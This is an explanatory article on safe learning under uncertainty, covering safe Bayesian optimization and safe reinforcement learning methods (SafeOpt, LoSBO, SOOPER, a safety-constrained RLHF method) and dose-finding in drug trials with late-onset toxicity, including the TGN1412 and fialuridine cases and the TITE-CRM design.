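SafeOpt turns this into an interval, μ(x) ± βσ(x), where the multiple β sets the level of caution. With β = 2, a reading of 1.5 and a noise variance of 0.05, the lower end of the interval is 0.99 at the tested setting, 0.33 at a neighbour with a correlation of 0.9, and −1.03 at a more distant setting with a correlation of 0.5. If the threshold is 0, the neighbour looks safe but the distant setting doesn't, even though its predicted mean is 0.71.

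If the noise variance is 0.5 instead, the same reading puts the lower end of the interval at −0.15 even at the setting just tested. Averaging ten independent readings divides the noise variance by ten, so ten readings that average 1.5 would restore the original intervals, but they would require ten trials on the machine.

### How the safe set grows

The original SafeOpt certifies new settings with a slope limit L, the most that the score can change per unit of distance. Write ℓₜ(x) for the lower end of the interval at x after the trials so far, and d(x, x′) for the distance between two settings. The safe set at step t is

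Sₜ = { x′ : ℓₜ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h for some x in Sₜ₋₁ }

A setting joins the safe set if some setting already in it scores high enough that the new one would still meet the threshold even if the score fell as steeply as possible between the two.

Suppose a machine has one dial, a threshold of 0 and a slope limit of 2. If the lower bound on the score at some position is 0.6, the score can't fall below 0 within 0.6 / 2 = 0.3 of that position, so SafeOpt certifies every position in that range. If noise cuts the lower bound to 0.2, SafeOpt certifies only the positions within 0.1. The noise slows learning but doesn't make it less safe, as long as the interval properly accounts for it.

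A slope limit that is too low is more dangerous. If the score can really change by 4 per unit, a lower bound of 0.6 justifies certifying only positions within 0.15. SafeOpt still certifies positions within 0.3, and the true score at the edge of that range could be as low as −0.6. More readings at the original position would not reveal the mistake, however precise.

SafeOpt then chooses what to try next from two groups of certified settings. Potential maximizers are settings that could still be the best, because the upper end of their interval is at least as high as the highest lower end in the safe set. Potential expanders are settings that would let SafeOpt certify at least one new setting if their true score were at the upper end of their interval. SafeOpt picks the setting with the widest interval from the two groups combined.

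Suppose one position has an interval from 1.0 to 1.2, and another, at the edge of the safe set, has an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. The edge position can't be the best, but if its score is 0.9, SafeOpt could certify positions up to 0.45 away as safe. Its interval is also four times as wide as the first position's, so SafeOpt tries it next. SafeOpt ignores a position in the middle of the safe set with an interval from 0.7 to 0.9, because it can't be the best and testing it can't expand the safe set.

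If the assumptions hold, SafeOpt stays above the threshold with high probability, and Sui and colleagues prove that it converges to the best setting it can reach safely. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to several safety limits at once and includes a proof that the safe set will grow within a limited number of trials if it can grow at all.

### Thirty trials on a quadrotor

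Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, were the first to use the method on a real robot, a small four-rotor drone called the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned the controller that moves the drone along one horizontal direction. It sets the drone's tilt to

u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v

where x is the drone's position, r is the target and v is the velocity. The two gains, k₁ and k₂, were the settings to learn. In each trial, the drone had five seconds to move to a target one metre away, while overhead cameras tracked it. The score penalized distance from the target, speed, tilt and control effort.

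The starting gains, both −0.4, gave a stable but poor controller. Berkenkamp and colleagues had to set the safety threshold below this controller's performance, because otherwise the algorithm would have had no margin to certify nearby gains as safe. They let it choose from 10,000 combinations of gains between −0.6 and 0.1, deliberately including positive gains that were certain to crash the drone.

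They also removed the slope limit, which they saw as one more number to tune, and certified a combination as safe if its whole interval, with β = 2, was above the threshold. The kernel then encoded the assumption about how fast the score can change. They set its length scale to 0.05 for both gains because they thought changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could greatly affect performance. They set the standard deviation of the noise to 10% of the initial controller's performance, mainly to cover differences in where the drone started.

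In 30 trials, the algorithm never tried gains that performed below the threshold, and it found a controller that moved the drone quickly and smoothly to the target. The first three trials were close to the starting gains. The algorithm then tried gains farther away to enlarge the safe set, and later tested more finely around the best gains. Ordinary Bayesian optimization, which uses the same kind of model without the safety rule, would have begun with an unstable controller that had both gains at 0.1, where the model was least certain.

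Thirty trials can't establish a low failure rate by themselves. Even if each had carried the same risk, the true rate could be as high as about 10% by the rule of three. The case for safety therefore depends on the model's assumptions and on treating a low score as a sign of danger. Berkenkamp and colleagues justify the latter by noting that an unstable controller typically scores much worse if the trial is long enough. Each trial ended before the next began, so the learner never had to act while an earlier outcome was pending.

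### The constants behind the guarantee

An interval of two standard deviations covers the true value about 95% of the time at a single setting, if the model is right. SafeOpt's proof needs more than that. With probability at least 1 − δ, the intervals have to contain the true score at every setting and after every trial. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a value of β that achieves this:

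βₜ = B + (R/√λ) · √( 2 ln( det(I + Kₜ/λ) / δ ) )

R measures the size of the noise, λ is the noise variance that the Gaussian process assumes, I is the identity matrix, and Kₜ is the matrix of kernel values for each pair of settings tried so far. B is an upper limit on the function's RKHS norm, which is larger for functions that take large values or change rapidly, as measured by the kernel.

As far as Fiedler and colleagues knew, every implementation of SafeOpt had replaced this formula with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed β of 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect, they generated 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10, for which the proper β is more than 10. On one of them, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with β = 2, and 2,862 of the runs tried an unsafe setting. None did with the proper formula and the true norm, but 1,338 did when the formula used a norm of 2.5 instead.

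They then ran each version 10,000 times on each of the 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. LoSBO, in the last row, is their own alternative.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Runs with a violation | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final score, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β fixed at 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
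| SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

An engineer who doesn't know the norm can't solve the problem by using a high estimate. At twice the true value, the intervals are so wide that about two-thirds of the runs never get started. Tuning β by trial and error would cause the violations that the algorithm is supposed to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of characterizing the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical limit.

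LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, does without the norm. After a reading y at setting x, it certifies every setting x′ for which

y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h

where E is the largest possible error in a reading. The proof takes one line. The true score at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L·d(x, x′) on the way to x′. The Gaussian process still chooses the next trial from the safe set, but it has no part in deciding what is safe, so an error in the model can waste trials without causing a violation. If L and E are right, the guarantee is certain, with no δ.

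LoSBO requires a hard limit on the noise, which normally distributed noise doesn't have. Fiedler and colleagues note that a setting just above the threshold can give a reading below it, which might trigger an unnecessary emergency stop. They suggest doubling E to avoid this. They have no proof that LoSBO will explore well, and suspect that it won't in some unusual cases, though they found none in their experiments.

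LoSBO still needs the slope limit. In the experiments, Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the true function and added 10%. The zeros in the table therefore show that the method is safe with the right constants, but someone tuning a real machine doesn't know the true function. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), the limit can come from knowledge of the physics or from a detailed simulation. This seems easier than finding a norm, because engineers often know roughly how sensitive a machine is to its controls.

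Measuring the slope limit on the machine itself is much harder. If readings of 0.8 and 0.6 at dial positions 0.1 apart are exact, the score changes by at least 2 per unit somewhere between them, but it could still change by 4 per unit elsewhere. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) makes the general point that data from only some of the settings can give a lower bound on the slope limit, but not the upper bound that safety requires. The readings would also have to come from settings already known to be safe.

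*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) develops a way to estimate the norm from samples, and one of its demonstrations uses 50 data points. For a machine that can be damaged, someone would first have to collect those points safely. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) lets users describe the noise in many ways, including from data, but still assumes they know the norm.

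Even with the right constants, SafeOpt and LoSBO are practical only for tuning a few settings at a time, because they check every combination on a grid. With a hundred values per gain, two gains give 10,000 combinations and four give 100 million. Fiedler and colleagues propose a variant that needs no grid and searches within the regions around past trials that LoSBO's rule certifies as safe.

### Safe regions the learner never reaches

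Suppose the dial is safe from 0 to 1, unsafe from 1 to 1.2, and safe again from 1.2 to 2, with the best setting at 1.6. A learner that starts at 0.5 will never find that setting. After each trial, the learner certifies every position within some distance of the one it tried, so it can't certify a position beyond the gap without also certifying the gap. If the slope limit is right, it never certifies an unsafe position. It therefore settles on the best position between 0 and 1, and can't tell from its readings that a better one exists.

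This is why the proofs guarantee only that the learner finds the best setting it can reach safely. Fiedler and colleagues didn't test this problem in their experiments, because they always chose a starting point in the same safe region as the best setting. An engineer who suspects there is a second safe region needs another starting point inside it, and has to know from some other source that this point is safe.

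A learner can also get stuck without any gap, if its safe actions give it no information. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) gives an example in which the only action known to be safe is zero, and the constraint value is the action multiplied by an unknown vector. The result is zero whatever the vector is, so the learner can repeat the safe action forever without ruling anything out, just as leaving a motor switched off would not show which speeds are safe.

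Their general algorithm keeps a list of the constraint functions that still fit the data. An action is in the optimistic set if at least one function on the list makes it safe, and in the pessimistic set if all of them do. A standard learning method recommends an action from the optimistic set, and the algorithm replaces it with one from the pessimistic set. Each round's trade-off is, in simplified form,

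V = (loss from the safe action − loss from the recommended action) − κ × (disagreement about the safe action)

The disagreement is the largest difference between the constraint values that the listed functions give for the action. It measures how much the learner could find out by taking that action. κ sets how much loss a unit of information is worth. A positive V means that caution caused more loss in that round than the available information was worth.

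Assuming losses are the same in every round, Sridharan and Yoo prove that safe learning is impossible if the average of V stays above zero in the long run no matter how the learner picks its safe actions. The learner can then know everything about a set of safe actions and still be unable to expand it, even though every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least some fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1 per round, the learner loses at least 100 over 1,000 rounds, and no algorithm can avoid this without risking a violation.

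Suppose the constraint is linear and the learner starts out knowing that every action within a distance b of zero is safe. If it can't yet be confident that its preferred action is safe, it can scale the action down until it can. For example, it might run a pump at 50% for now when it would prefer 80%. With d dimensions and T rounds, total regret then grows at most roughly as (d/b)√T, so the average loss per round goes to zero. Halving the radius of the initial safe region doubles this bound.

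The difficulty also disappears if the limit applies only to the total violation over a long run. The learner can then take actions from the optimistic set and learn from those that turn out to be unsafe. So the learner needs an informative starting set because every round must stay within the limit.

### A cautious policy in place of a safe set

SafeOpt chooses one setting for a whole trial. A robot that makes a new decision many times a second has far too many possible policies to put on a grid. Wendl and colleagues instead have the designer supply a cautious baseline policy. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the learner act until the harm it might cause comes close to exceeding the budget, then switches to the baseline.

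Before each action, SOOPER checks whether

(harm so far) + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

where d is the harm budget for the episode. Q is a pessimistic forecast of the harm that would follow if the learner took action a in state s and the baseline policy took over from there. The discount γ, slightly below 1, gives later harm less weight, and SOOPER applies it to the harm so far as well. Ignoring the discount, suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has used 6. If the forecast is 3, the learner's action goes ahead. If it is 5, the baseline policy acts instead.

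The forecast comes from a learned model of how the robot moves, with a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. As data accumulate, the penalty shrinks and the learner gets more freedom, much as SafeOpt's safe set grows when its intervals narrow. Between episodes, the learner practises inside the model. A practice run ends as soon as the baseline would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of what the baseline would have earned. It therefore gains by finding better routes than the baseline's that don't trigger the takeover. It also receives a bonus for visiting uncertain places, even unpromising ones, because the best policy may not count as safe until the model improves.

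Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps average harm within the budget in every episode and its average regret goes to zero. The designer no longer has to list safe settings, but the other assumptions remain. The proof assumes a known bound on the norm of the robot's dynamics and known limits on how fast the dynamics, the reward and the cost can change. It also requires the baseline's expected future harm from any state to be no greater than the optimal policy's. This last requirement is demanding, because the baseline may have to take over in a situation its designer never considered.

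The experiments used a group of neural networks instead of the model in the proof, and SOOPER measured its uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. Wendl and colleagues report that this was reliable in practice. But it is an empirical substitute, like the fixed β in SafeOpt, and the proof applies only if the true dynamics stay within the range estimated from the networks.

In five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained the baseline under one set of dynamics and let SOOPER learn under another. SOOPER stayed within the harm budget throughout learning in all five, and its final performance matched or beat that of every competing method that also stayed within the budget. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Starting from a baseline policy trained in a simulator based on the car's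 physics, SOOPER roughly doubled the baseline's reward in five repetitions without exceeding the harm budget, despite small delays in the car's controls and cameras. All of this learning took place in episodes, with a reset after each. Wendl and colleagues leave learning without resets, and limits that apply to particular states, for future work.

### Cheaper computation for a rover

The computing time for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times as many measurements take about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, consider a planetary rover with a weak onboard computer. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, estimates the safety of each map cell from a weighted average of nearby measurements. It keeps running totals for each cell, so each new measurement takes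 the same small amount of work however many came before.

The error of such an average is at most Lλ plus a noise term, where L is the slope limit and λ is the radius within which measurements are included. More data shrink the noise term but not Lλ, because the measurements come from cells whose true values may differ from that of the cell being estimated. Murali and colleagues need a known L, a safe starting area and a map of how the rover's actions move it, but no norm limit. They certify a cell only if the rover can reach it and get back.

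CoLSafe-MDP was tested in simulation on real elevation data from Mars, using a 40-by-40 grid. Cells steeper than 29 degrees, about a sixth of the total, counted as unsafe. The algorithm reportedly certified nearly three times as many safe cells as an earlier method based on Gaussian processes, and its exploration phase took 0.79 seconds of computing instead of 10.73. It had no violations, while the earlier method had one.

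The earlier method ran with a rule that stops exploration once the best route no longer seems to need new territory, which probably explains part of the difference in certified cells. CoLSafe-MDP also needs more measurements to expand its safe set, which is a good trade when computing is the bottleneck but a poor one when each measurement wears the machine. Murali and colleagues used a slope limit of 0.08 for the Martian terrain, the same value as for their randomly generated test grids. The clean safety record is encouraging, but the limit was not based on knowledge of Mars.

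### Safe updates from human feedback

Companies often fine-tune language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) require every version of the model that produces answers during training to meet a threshold for average harmlessness. This includes the slightly altered versions that their method uses only to find out which changes would help.

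The starting point is a model already known to meet the limit with some margin, such as one trained on good example answers. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, ZO-LBPG, then maximizes

helpfulness + η · log(margin)

where η is a small positive number and the margin is the amount by which average harmlessness exceeds the limit. (With several limits, there is a logarithm for each.) As the margin approaches zero, its logarithm falls without bound, so the score becomes very bad just before a violation. The push away from the limit is proportional to 1/margin, which makes it ten times as strong at a margin of 0.05 as at 0.5.

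In each round, evaluators first say whether individual answers are acceptable, which gives an estimate of the margin. They then compare pairs of answers from the current model and a slightly altered one, which shows the direction in which helpfulness and harmlessness improve. The algorithm takes the low end of the plausible range for the margin and limits each update to using up at most half of it. If the low estimate is 0.2, at least 0.1 remains after the update.

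Chen and colleagues compared this with a method that adjusts a penalty for harm as it goes. In a small artificial problem, about two-thirds of the penalty method's intermediate policies broke a limit, while none of ZO-LBPG's did. They then trained a language model with 3 billion parameters, adjusting only eight of them through a small add-on. In this test, 43.5% of the penalty method's versions had a negative estimated margin, compared with none of ZO-LBPG's. The penalty method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.94, while ZO-LBPG raised it to 2.74. The penalty method's versions that met the limit still averaged 2.86, so its advantage did not come only from its unsafe versions.

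The evaluators in both experiments were simulated, and it is hard to see how people could replace them. Each update of the language model used 1,024 single answers and 512 pairs, with 256 evaluators for every question. If the evaluators compare each pair for both helpfulness and harmlessness, they make about 524,000 judgements per update, or 157 million over the 300 updates of a run. In theory, halving the permitted gap from the best safe policy multiplies the leading term in the required number of judgements by 256.

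Like SafeOpt, the method needs constants for how fast harmlessness can change as the model's parameters change. It also requires a known relation between an answer's true harmlessness and the chance that an evaluator accepts it. The experiments used the Bradley–Terry model both to generate the judgements and to interpret them, so the assumed relation was exactly right. It might not be right for real people. Li and colleagues found that this model tends to underestimate rare, severe harm, which suggests that the estimated margin could be too large.

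## Drug trials in which toxicity appears late

Each trial in Berkenkamp and colleagues' drone experiment ended before the next began. In a drug trial, harm can take hours or months to appear. Investigators may treat the next person before it does, so the time they leave between people matters as much as the dose.

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men in London took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that activates T cells, a type of white blood cell. Six received the drug and two a placebo. Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, who treated the men in intensive care, report in *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (2006) that the infusions began at 8 a.m. and were 10 minutes apart. Five of the six men given the drug developed a severe headache after a median of 60 minutes (range 50 to 90), and all six had back pain within 95 minutes. Their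 blood pressure fell after about four hours. Within 12 to 16 hours of the infusion, all six were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. They all survived, but two needed intensive organ support, one for 8 days and the other for 16.

The sixth man received the drug at 9 a.m., according to the Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007). No headache began less than 50 minutes after an infusion, so the first warning came no earlier than about 8:50 a.m., when only one dose remained. *TGN1412*, a review by Attarwala (2010), puts the first symptoms within minutes of infusion, but the doctors who treated the men recorded no symptoms that early.

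### One person first

The investigators planned to test four doses on four groups of eight people, observing each group for 14 days before giving the next group a higher dose. This left time for delayed harm to appear between doses, but everyone within a group would receive the infusion on the same morning. The Royal Statistical Society found no compelling reason to dose a group together apart from speed, cost, convenience and more uniform measurements. It recommended a "proper interval" between people, long enough for problems to emerge in one before the next receives the drug.

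A gap of two hours would have limited the harm to one man instead of six, provided the investigators treated a severe headache and back pain as reasons to stop. The Society also suggested treating people in pairs, one on the drug and one on placebo. With six pairs treated a day apart, testing the first dose would have taken six days instead of about an hour.

Nobody doubted that the drug had made the six men ill, although a standard significance test on the outcome (six out of six ill on the drug, none out of two on placebo) gives a P-value of 0.036, which would normally count as modest evidence. As the Society pointed out, people already knew that such reactions are almost impossible after a placebo, and the timing also implicated the drug. With that knowledge, one case would have been convincing, so the other five added little to the evidence.

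Laboratory tests might have given an earlier warning than the symptoms did if the results had arrived in time. The protocol included blood samples one and four hours after the infusion to measure cytokines, the proteins through which immune cells trigger inflammation. But the samples went to an outside laboratory, so the results weren't available to guide treatment as the men grew worse. The Society recommended that protocols state how long safety results take to come back.

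For trials of novel, potentially higher-risk drugs, an expert group set up by the British government and led by Gordon Duff recommended giving the first dose to one person, then waiting long enough for any reaction to develop (CORDIS, *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*). This precaution works best when a drug harms nearly everyone who takes it. If it harms one person in three, the first person has a two-thirds chance of being fine. The wait also has to be longer than the delay before harm appears, which the investigators may not know.

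### Why the monkeys stayed well

The men received 0.1 mg of the drug per kilogram of body weight. Monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram for four consecutive weeks, so the human dose seemed to have a 500-fold safety margin.

An animal test is a simulation in which the animal's body stands in for a person's. A safety margin allows for the possibility that people are more sensitive than the animals. If people react to a tenth of the dose that affects monkeys, a 500-fold margin is ample. But the margin may be worthless if the animals lack the mechanism that causes the harm, because then no dose given to them would reveal it.

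TGN1412 binds to CD28, a molecule on the surface of T cells. After the trial, some researchers suspected that the monkeys' CD28 differed slightly from the human version. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* sequenced the gene in 25 monkeys and found that the part of the molecule outside the cell was identical to the human one. The drug also bound to monkey and human T cells about equally well, but it did not set off the calcium response in monkey cells that it produced in human ones.

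The likely explanation involves effector memory T cells, which remain in the body after an infection and release cytokines quickly when the infection returns. These cells carry CD28 in humans, but *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* reports that the corresponding cells in macaques, the monkeys used in the tests, lose it as they mature. Tests in laboratory mice and rats could not have revealed the danger either, because these animals live in such clean conditions that they never develop the cells. Researchers proposed this mechanism only in 2010, as *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* recounts, so the investigators could not have used it to choose a better animal.

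They had other evidence, however. Some of the monkeys' cytokine levels had risen moderately, which Attarwala lists among the signs that should have prompted more caution. *Living in LALA land* (Hale, 2024) reproduces a graph from the developer's brochure that shows human blood cells releasing large amounts of cytokines when exposed to the drug. The public and the expert panel received a version of the brochure without this graph, which the British regulator released only after years of litigation. An immunologist had written to the ethics committee that a cytokine reaction was possible but that the risk was low. The people deciding on the trial gave more weight to the healthy monkeys than to the warning from human cells.

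Even when animals and people react in similar ways, a human response is hard to predict from a few species. *Beyond Body Weight* (Mallillin, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical drug whose rate of removal from the blood is known in four species. A line through the four points fits well and predicts a human rate of 110 millilitres per minute. But people are much heavier than any of the four species, and the 95% prediction interval runs from about 6 to 1,970 millilitres per minute. The good fit is a poor guide to how far off the prediction might be, because it measures agreement only within the range of the animals' weights.

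### Harm that outlasts the test

Fialuridine, an experimental treatment for hepatitis B, caused fatal liver damage in a 1993 trial. Animals had tolerated doses a hundred times higher than the human one, and a pilot study of 43 patients who took the drug for two or four weeks had shown no sign of liver damage at first examination. In the thirteenth week of the next trial, one patient suddenly developed liver failure. The investigators stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients later developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants.

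The investigators could do nothing about the effects of doses already given, just as a lender who stops making loans after the first default may still lose money on earlier ones. Dosing one person first would not have helped unless they had waited more than three months before dosing others. A longer animal test might have helped. In later experiments, woodchucks infected with a hepatitis virus seemed well for the first eight weeks, but from the twelfth week on they lost weight and showed damage to their mitochondria, which supply cells with energy. Even in a suitable animal, therefore, a two-month test would have made the drug look safe.

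In 2016, a healthy volunteer in France died in a trial of BIA 10-2474, a drug that blocks an enzyme called fatty acid amide hydrolase. Other drugs of this type had raised no safety concerns when tested in people. According to Reijntjes, Albayaty and colleagues (2018), in *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*, the trial protocol included little data on what this drug did in the body and did not explain how its developers had calculated the dose at which animals showed no harm. The other drugs were not similar enough to BIA 10-2474 for their safety record to predict its effects.

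The European Medicines Agency issued its first guideline on reducing the risks of first-in-human trials in 2007, after TGN1412, and revised it after the death in France. The revision took effect in February 2018. The agency advises that healthy volunteers should normally start below the dose at which the drug has any effect on the body. TGN1412's developers had calculated their starting dose by taking the highest dose that seemed harmless in monkeys and dividing it by a safety factor. Basing the calculation on the lowest dose expected to have any effect gives a different starting dose, particularly if the estimate uses human cells. The agency also asks investigators to set in advance a maximum exposure, a maximum duration of treatment for each group and rules for stopping, and to review results as they come in.

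These changes make the first doses safer, but they don't settle how investigators should test several doses of a drug whose toxicity takes months to appear.

### The cost of waiting and of not waiting

Cancer trials often face this problem. Investigators in a first trial of a cancer drug usually look for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose whose risk of severe side effects is acceptable. They call these side effects dose-limiting toxicities and commonly set the acceptable risk at 20% to 30%, because many of the patients have run out of other treatments and a dose that is too low may not help them. A violation here means treating patients at a dose whose risk exceeds the acceptable level.

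Patients receive cancer drugs in cycles of several weeks, and most trials count only toxicities from the first cycle. *Dose finding studies for therapies with late‐onset toxicities* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2022) cites a review by Postel-Vinay and colleagues of 445 patients in 36 trials, in which 57% of severe toxicities came after the first cycle. If a dose eventually caused severe toxicity in 40% of patients, and the same proportion of cases came after the first cycle, about 17% of patients would have a severe toxicity in the first cycle and the dose would pass a limit of 20%.

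Waiting for every patient to finish avoids that mistake but slows the trial down. With ten groups of patients and 18 weeks of follow-up each, the trial takes 180 weeks. If a new group starts every six weeks, it takes 72, but two earlier groups are still part-way through treatment when investigators choose a dose. *Handling Incomplete or Late-Onset Toxicities in Early-Phase Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (Yin, Mander and colleagues, 2024) describes a real trial of cisplatin, a chemotherapy drug, in pancreatic cancer. The trial took 75 weeks. By the paper's calculation, it would have taken 162 if each patient had needed to finish follow-up before the next dose decision.

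Even a short follow-up period causes the same difficulty when recruitment is fast. If one patient joins every week and toxicity can take 28 days to appear, three of the first four outcomes are still pending when the fifth patient arrives.

### Partial credit for partial follow-up

The time-to-event continual reassessment method, or TITE-CRM, lets a trial continue while outcomes are pending. Cheung and Chappell introduced it in 2000, extending an earlier method that required complete follow-up. *Practicalities in running early-phase trials* (van Werkhoven, Hinsley and colleagues, 2020) explains how it works.

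Before the trial, the investigators guess the risk of toxicity at each dose, perhaps from animal studies or from how patients fare on the standard treatment alone. A common choice for the dose-toxicity curve is

F(d, β) = d^exp(β)

where d is the guessed risk at a dose and β is an unknown number that the trial has to estimate. If β is 0, the guesses are right. A positive β lowers the risk at every dose, and a negative one raises it. For example, if exp(β) is 2, guesses of 30% and 50% become 9% and 25%. A result at one dose therefore changes the estimates for all of them, much as the kernel let SafeOpt predict the score of an untried setting.

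Each patient i then receives a weight wᵢ. For a patient without toxicity, it is usually the share of the follow-up period completed so far. A patient with toxicity has a weight of 1, however early it came. The likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed results for a given β, is

L(β) = ∏ᵢ [wᵢF(dᵢ, β)]^yᵢ · [1 − wᵢF(dᵢ, β)]^(1−yᵢ)

where yᵢ is 1 if patient i has had a toxicity and 0 otherwise. A patient with toxicity contributes F to the product, and a patient without contributes 1 − wᵢF.

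Suppose three patients have taken a dose with a risk of 0.3, and none has had a toxicity. One has completed all three cycles of follow-up and the other two have completed one. The likelihood is

(1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.1) = 0.567

If the investigators counted all three patients as having completed follow-up without toxicity, the probability of that result at a toxicity risk of 0.3 would be 0.7³, or 0.343. This is lower than the figure that accounts for incomplete follow-up, so a risk of 0.3 would seem less consistent with the results than it is, and the dose would look safer.

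To choose the next dose, the investigators use the likelihood to update their starting belief about β, then put the average β from the updated belief into the curve. They pick the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, or in some trials the highest dose whose estimated risk is below it. Suppose there are four doses with guessed risks of 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, the target is 30%, and the starting belief about β is a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The three patients took the lowest dose. The estimated risks depend on how the investigators count the two unfinished patients.

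| Weight of each unfinished patient | Dose 1 | Dose 2 | Dose 3 | Dose 4 | Dose closest to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as if complete) | 7% | 14% | 22% | 33% | Dose 4 |
| 1/3 (TITE-CRM) | 14% | 22% | 32% | 43% | Dose 3 |
| 0 (ignored) | 17% | 26% | 36% | 47% | Dose 2 |

In practice, most trials limit how far the dose can rise in one step, so they would not jump from dose 1 to dose 3 or 4 based on results from three patients. This limit protects the next patients from some of the model's mistakes.

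### When toxicity comes in the last cycle

A weight of one-third after one cycle out of three is right only if toxicity is equally likely to appear at any time. In general, the weight should be the share of toxicities within the follow-up period that would have appeared by that point. If every toxicity comes in the last cycle, a patient who has finished only the first provides no information about the risk and should have a weight of 0. The likelihood in the example is then 0.7, and the last row of the table gives the right estimates. With equal weights, the investigators would underestimate the risk and choose a dose one step too high.

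The error grows as more patients join. Suppose three patients start at the beginning of each cycle. When the third group arrives, the first has completed two cycles and the second has completed one. The weights add up to 3, as if three patients had finished treatment unharmed, although nobody has reached the cycle in which the harm occurs. By the time the first group finishes, nine patients have started treatment, some perhaps at higher doses than the first group. Toxicities then count in full and the estimates rise, but the patients already treated remain at risk. The final recommendation is less affected because the investigators make it after everyone's follow-up is complete.

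A trial becomes too cautious if it gives too little weight to patients who have passed the period of highest risk. If most toxicity comes in the first cycle, a patient who completes that cycle without harm should get more than one-third of full weight.

Investigators can adjust the weights if they know when to expect harm. In a lung cancer trial that combined the drug olaparib with radiotherapy, the investigators followed patients for a year and expected about half of the toxicities in the first three months. A patient who reached three months without toxicity had a weight of 0.5, instead of the 0.25 that weighting every month equally would give. The investigators also reduced the weight of patients who had no toxicity but had taken less than 80% of the planned olaparib, because these patients provided weaker evidence about the full dose. If a patient who had taken less than 80% did have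 a toxicity, it counted in full.

Another safeguard is to require some complete follow-up before raising the dose. CHARIOT, a British trial in oesophageal cancer, follows its first three patients for the full 24 weeks before anyone can receive a higher dose. Van Werkhoven and colleagues also describe a way to decide whether to pause recruitment. The investigators calculate the next dose twice, once as if every patient still in follow-up will have a toxicity and once as if none will. If both calculations give the same dose, waiting for those patients' results would not change it.

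Such rules protect patients only if investigators apply them correctly. The cisplatin trial required two patients to complete nine weeks at a dose before the next patient could receive a higher one. Yin and colleagues reconstructed the trial and found that the fifth patient received a higher dose when only the first had completed nine weeks. They suggest that the investigators may have added up all the patients' follow-up until it reached 18 weeks. But four patients followed for four and a half weeks each also total 18 weeks, and none of them has been followed long enough to reveal a toxicity that appears in week eight.

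That trial eventually recommended a dose at which none of five patients had a dose-limiting toxicity, and estimated the risk at that dose to be 20%. Those five results alone are compatible with a risk of up to about 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Any greater confidence in the dose had to come from the results at other doses, the assumed relationship between dose and toxicity, and the starting beliefs.

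### Eight designs in simulation

Barnett and colleagues compared eight designs for choosing doses when toxicity may appear late. They based their simulated trials on a real trial of a radioactive antibody for cancer. Each simulated trial had six possible doses and up to 30 patients, who joined in groups of three at the start of each six-week cycle and were followed for three cycles. The target risk of toxicity was 39.1% over the three cycles, equivalent to 30% in the first. They ran each design 5,000 times in each of 17 scenarios, four of which they discussed in detail.

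Five of the designs fit a model across all doses: the original TITE-CRM, a version with a two-parameter curve, a method that estimates the risk in each cycle separately, and two methods that also use the severity of side effects. The other three designs (TITE-BOIN, TITE-mTPI2 and rolling mTPI2) rely mainly on results at the current dose, and investigators can look up each decision in a table prepared before the trial.

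No design was best in every scenario. With few rules for stopping early, the two-parameter TITE-CRM found the right dose in 87% of trials when it was the lowest of the six, compared with 80% for the original version. When the fourth dose was right, both found it in fewer than 30% of trials. That scenario was hard because the third and fourth doses had nearly the same risk. Even a benchmark that used the outcome each patient would have had at every dose picked the right one only half the time.

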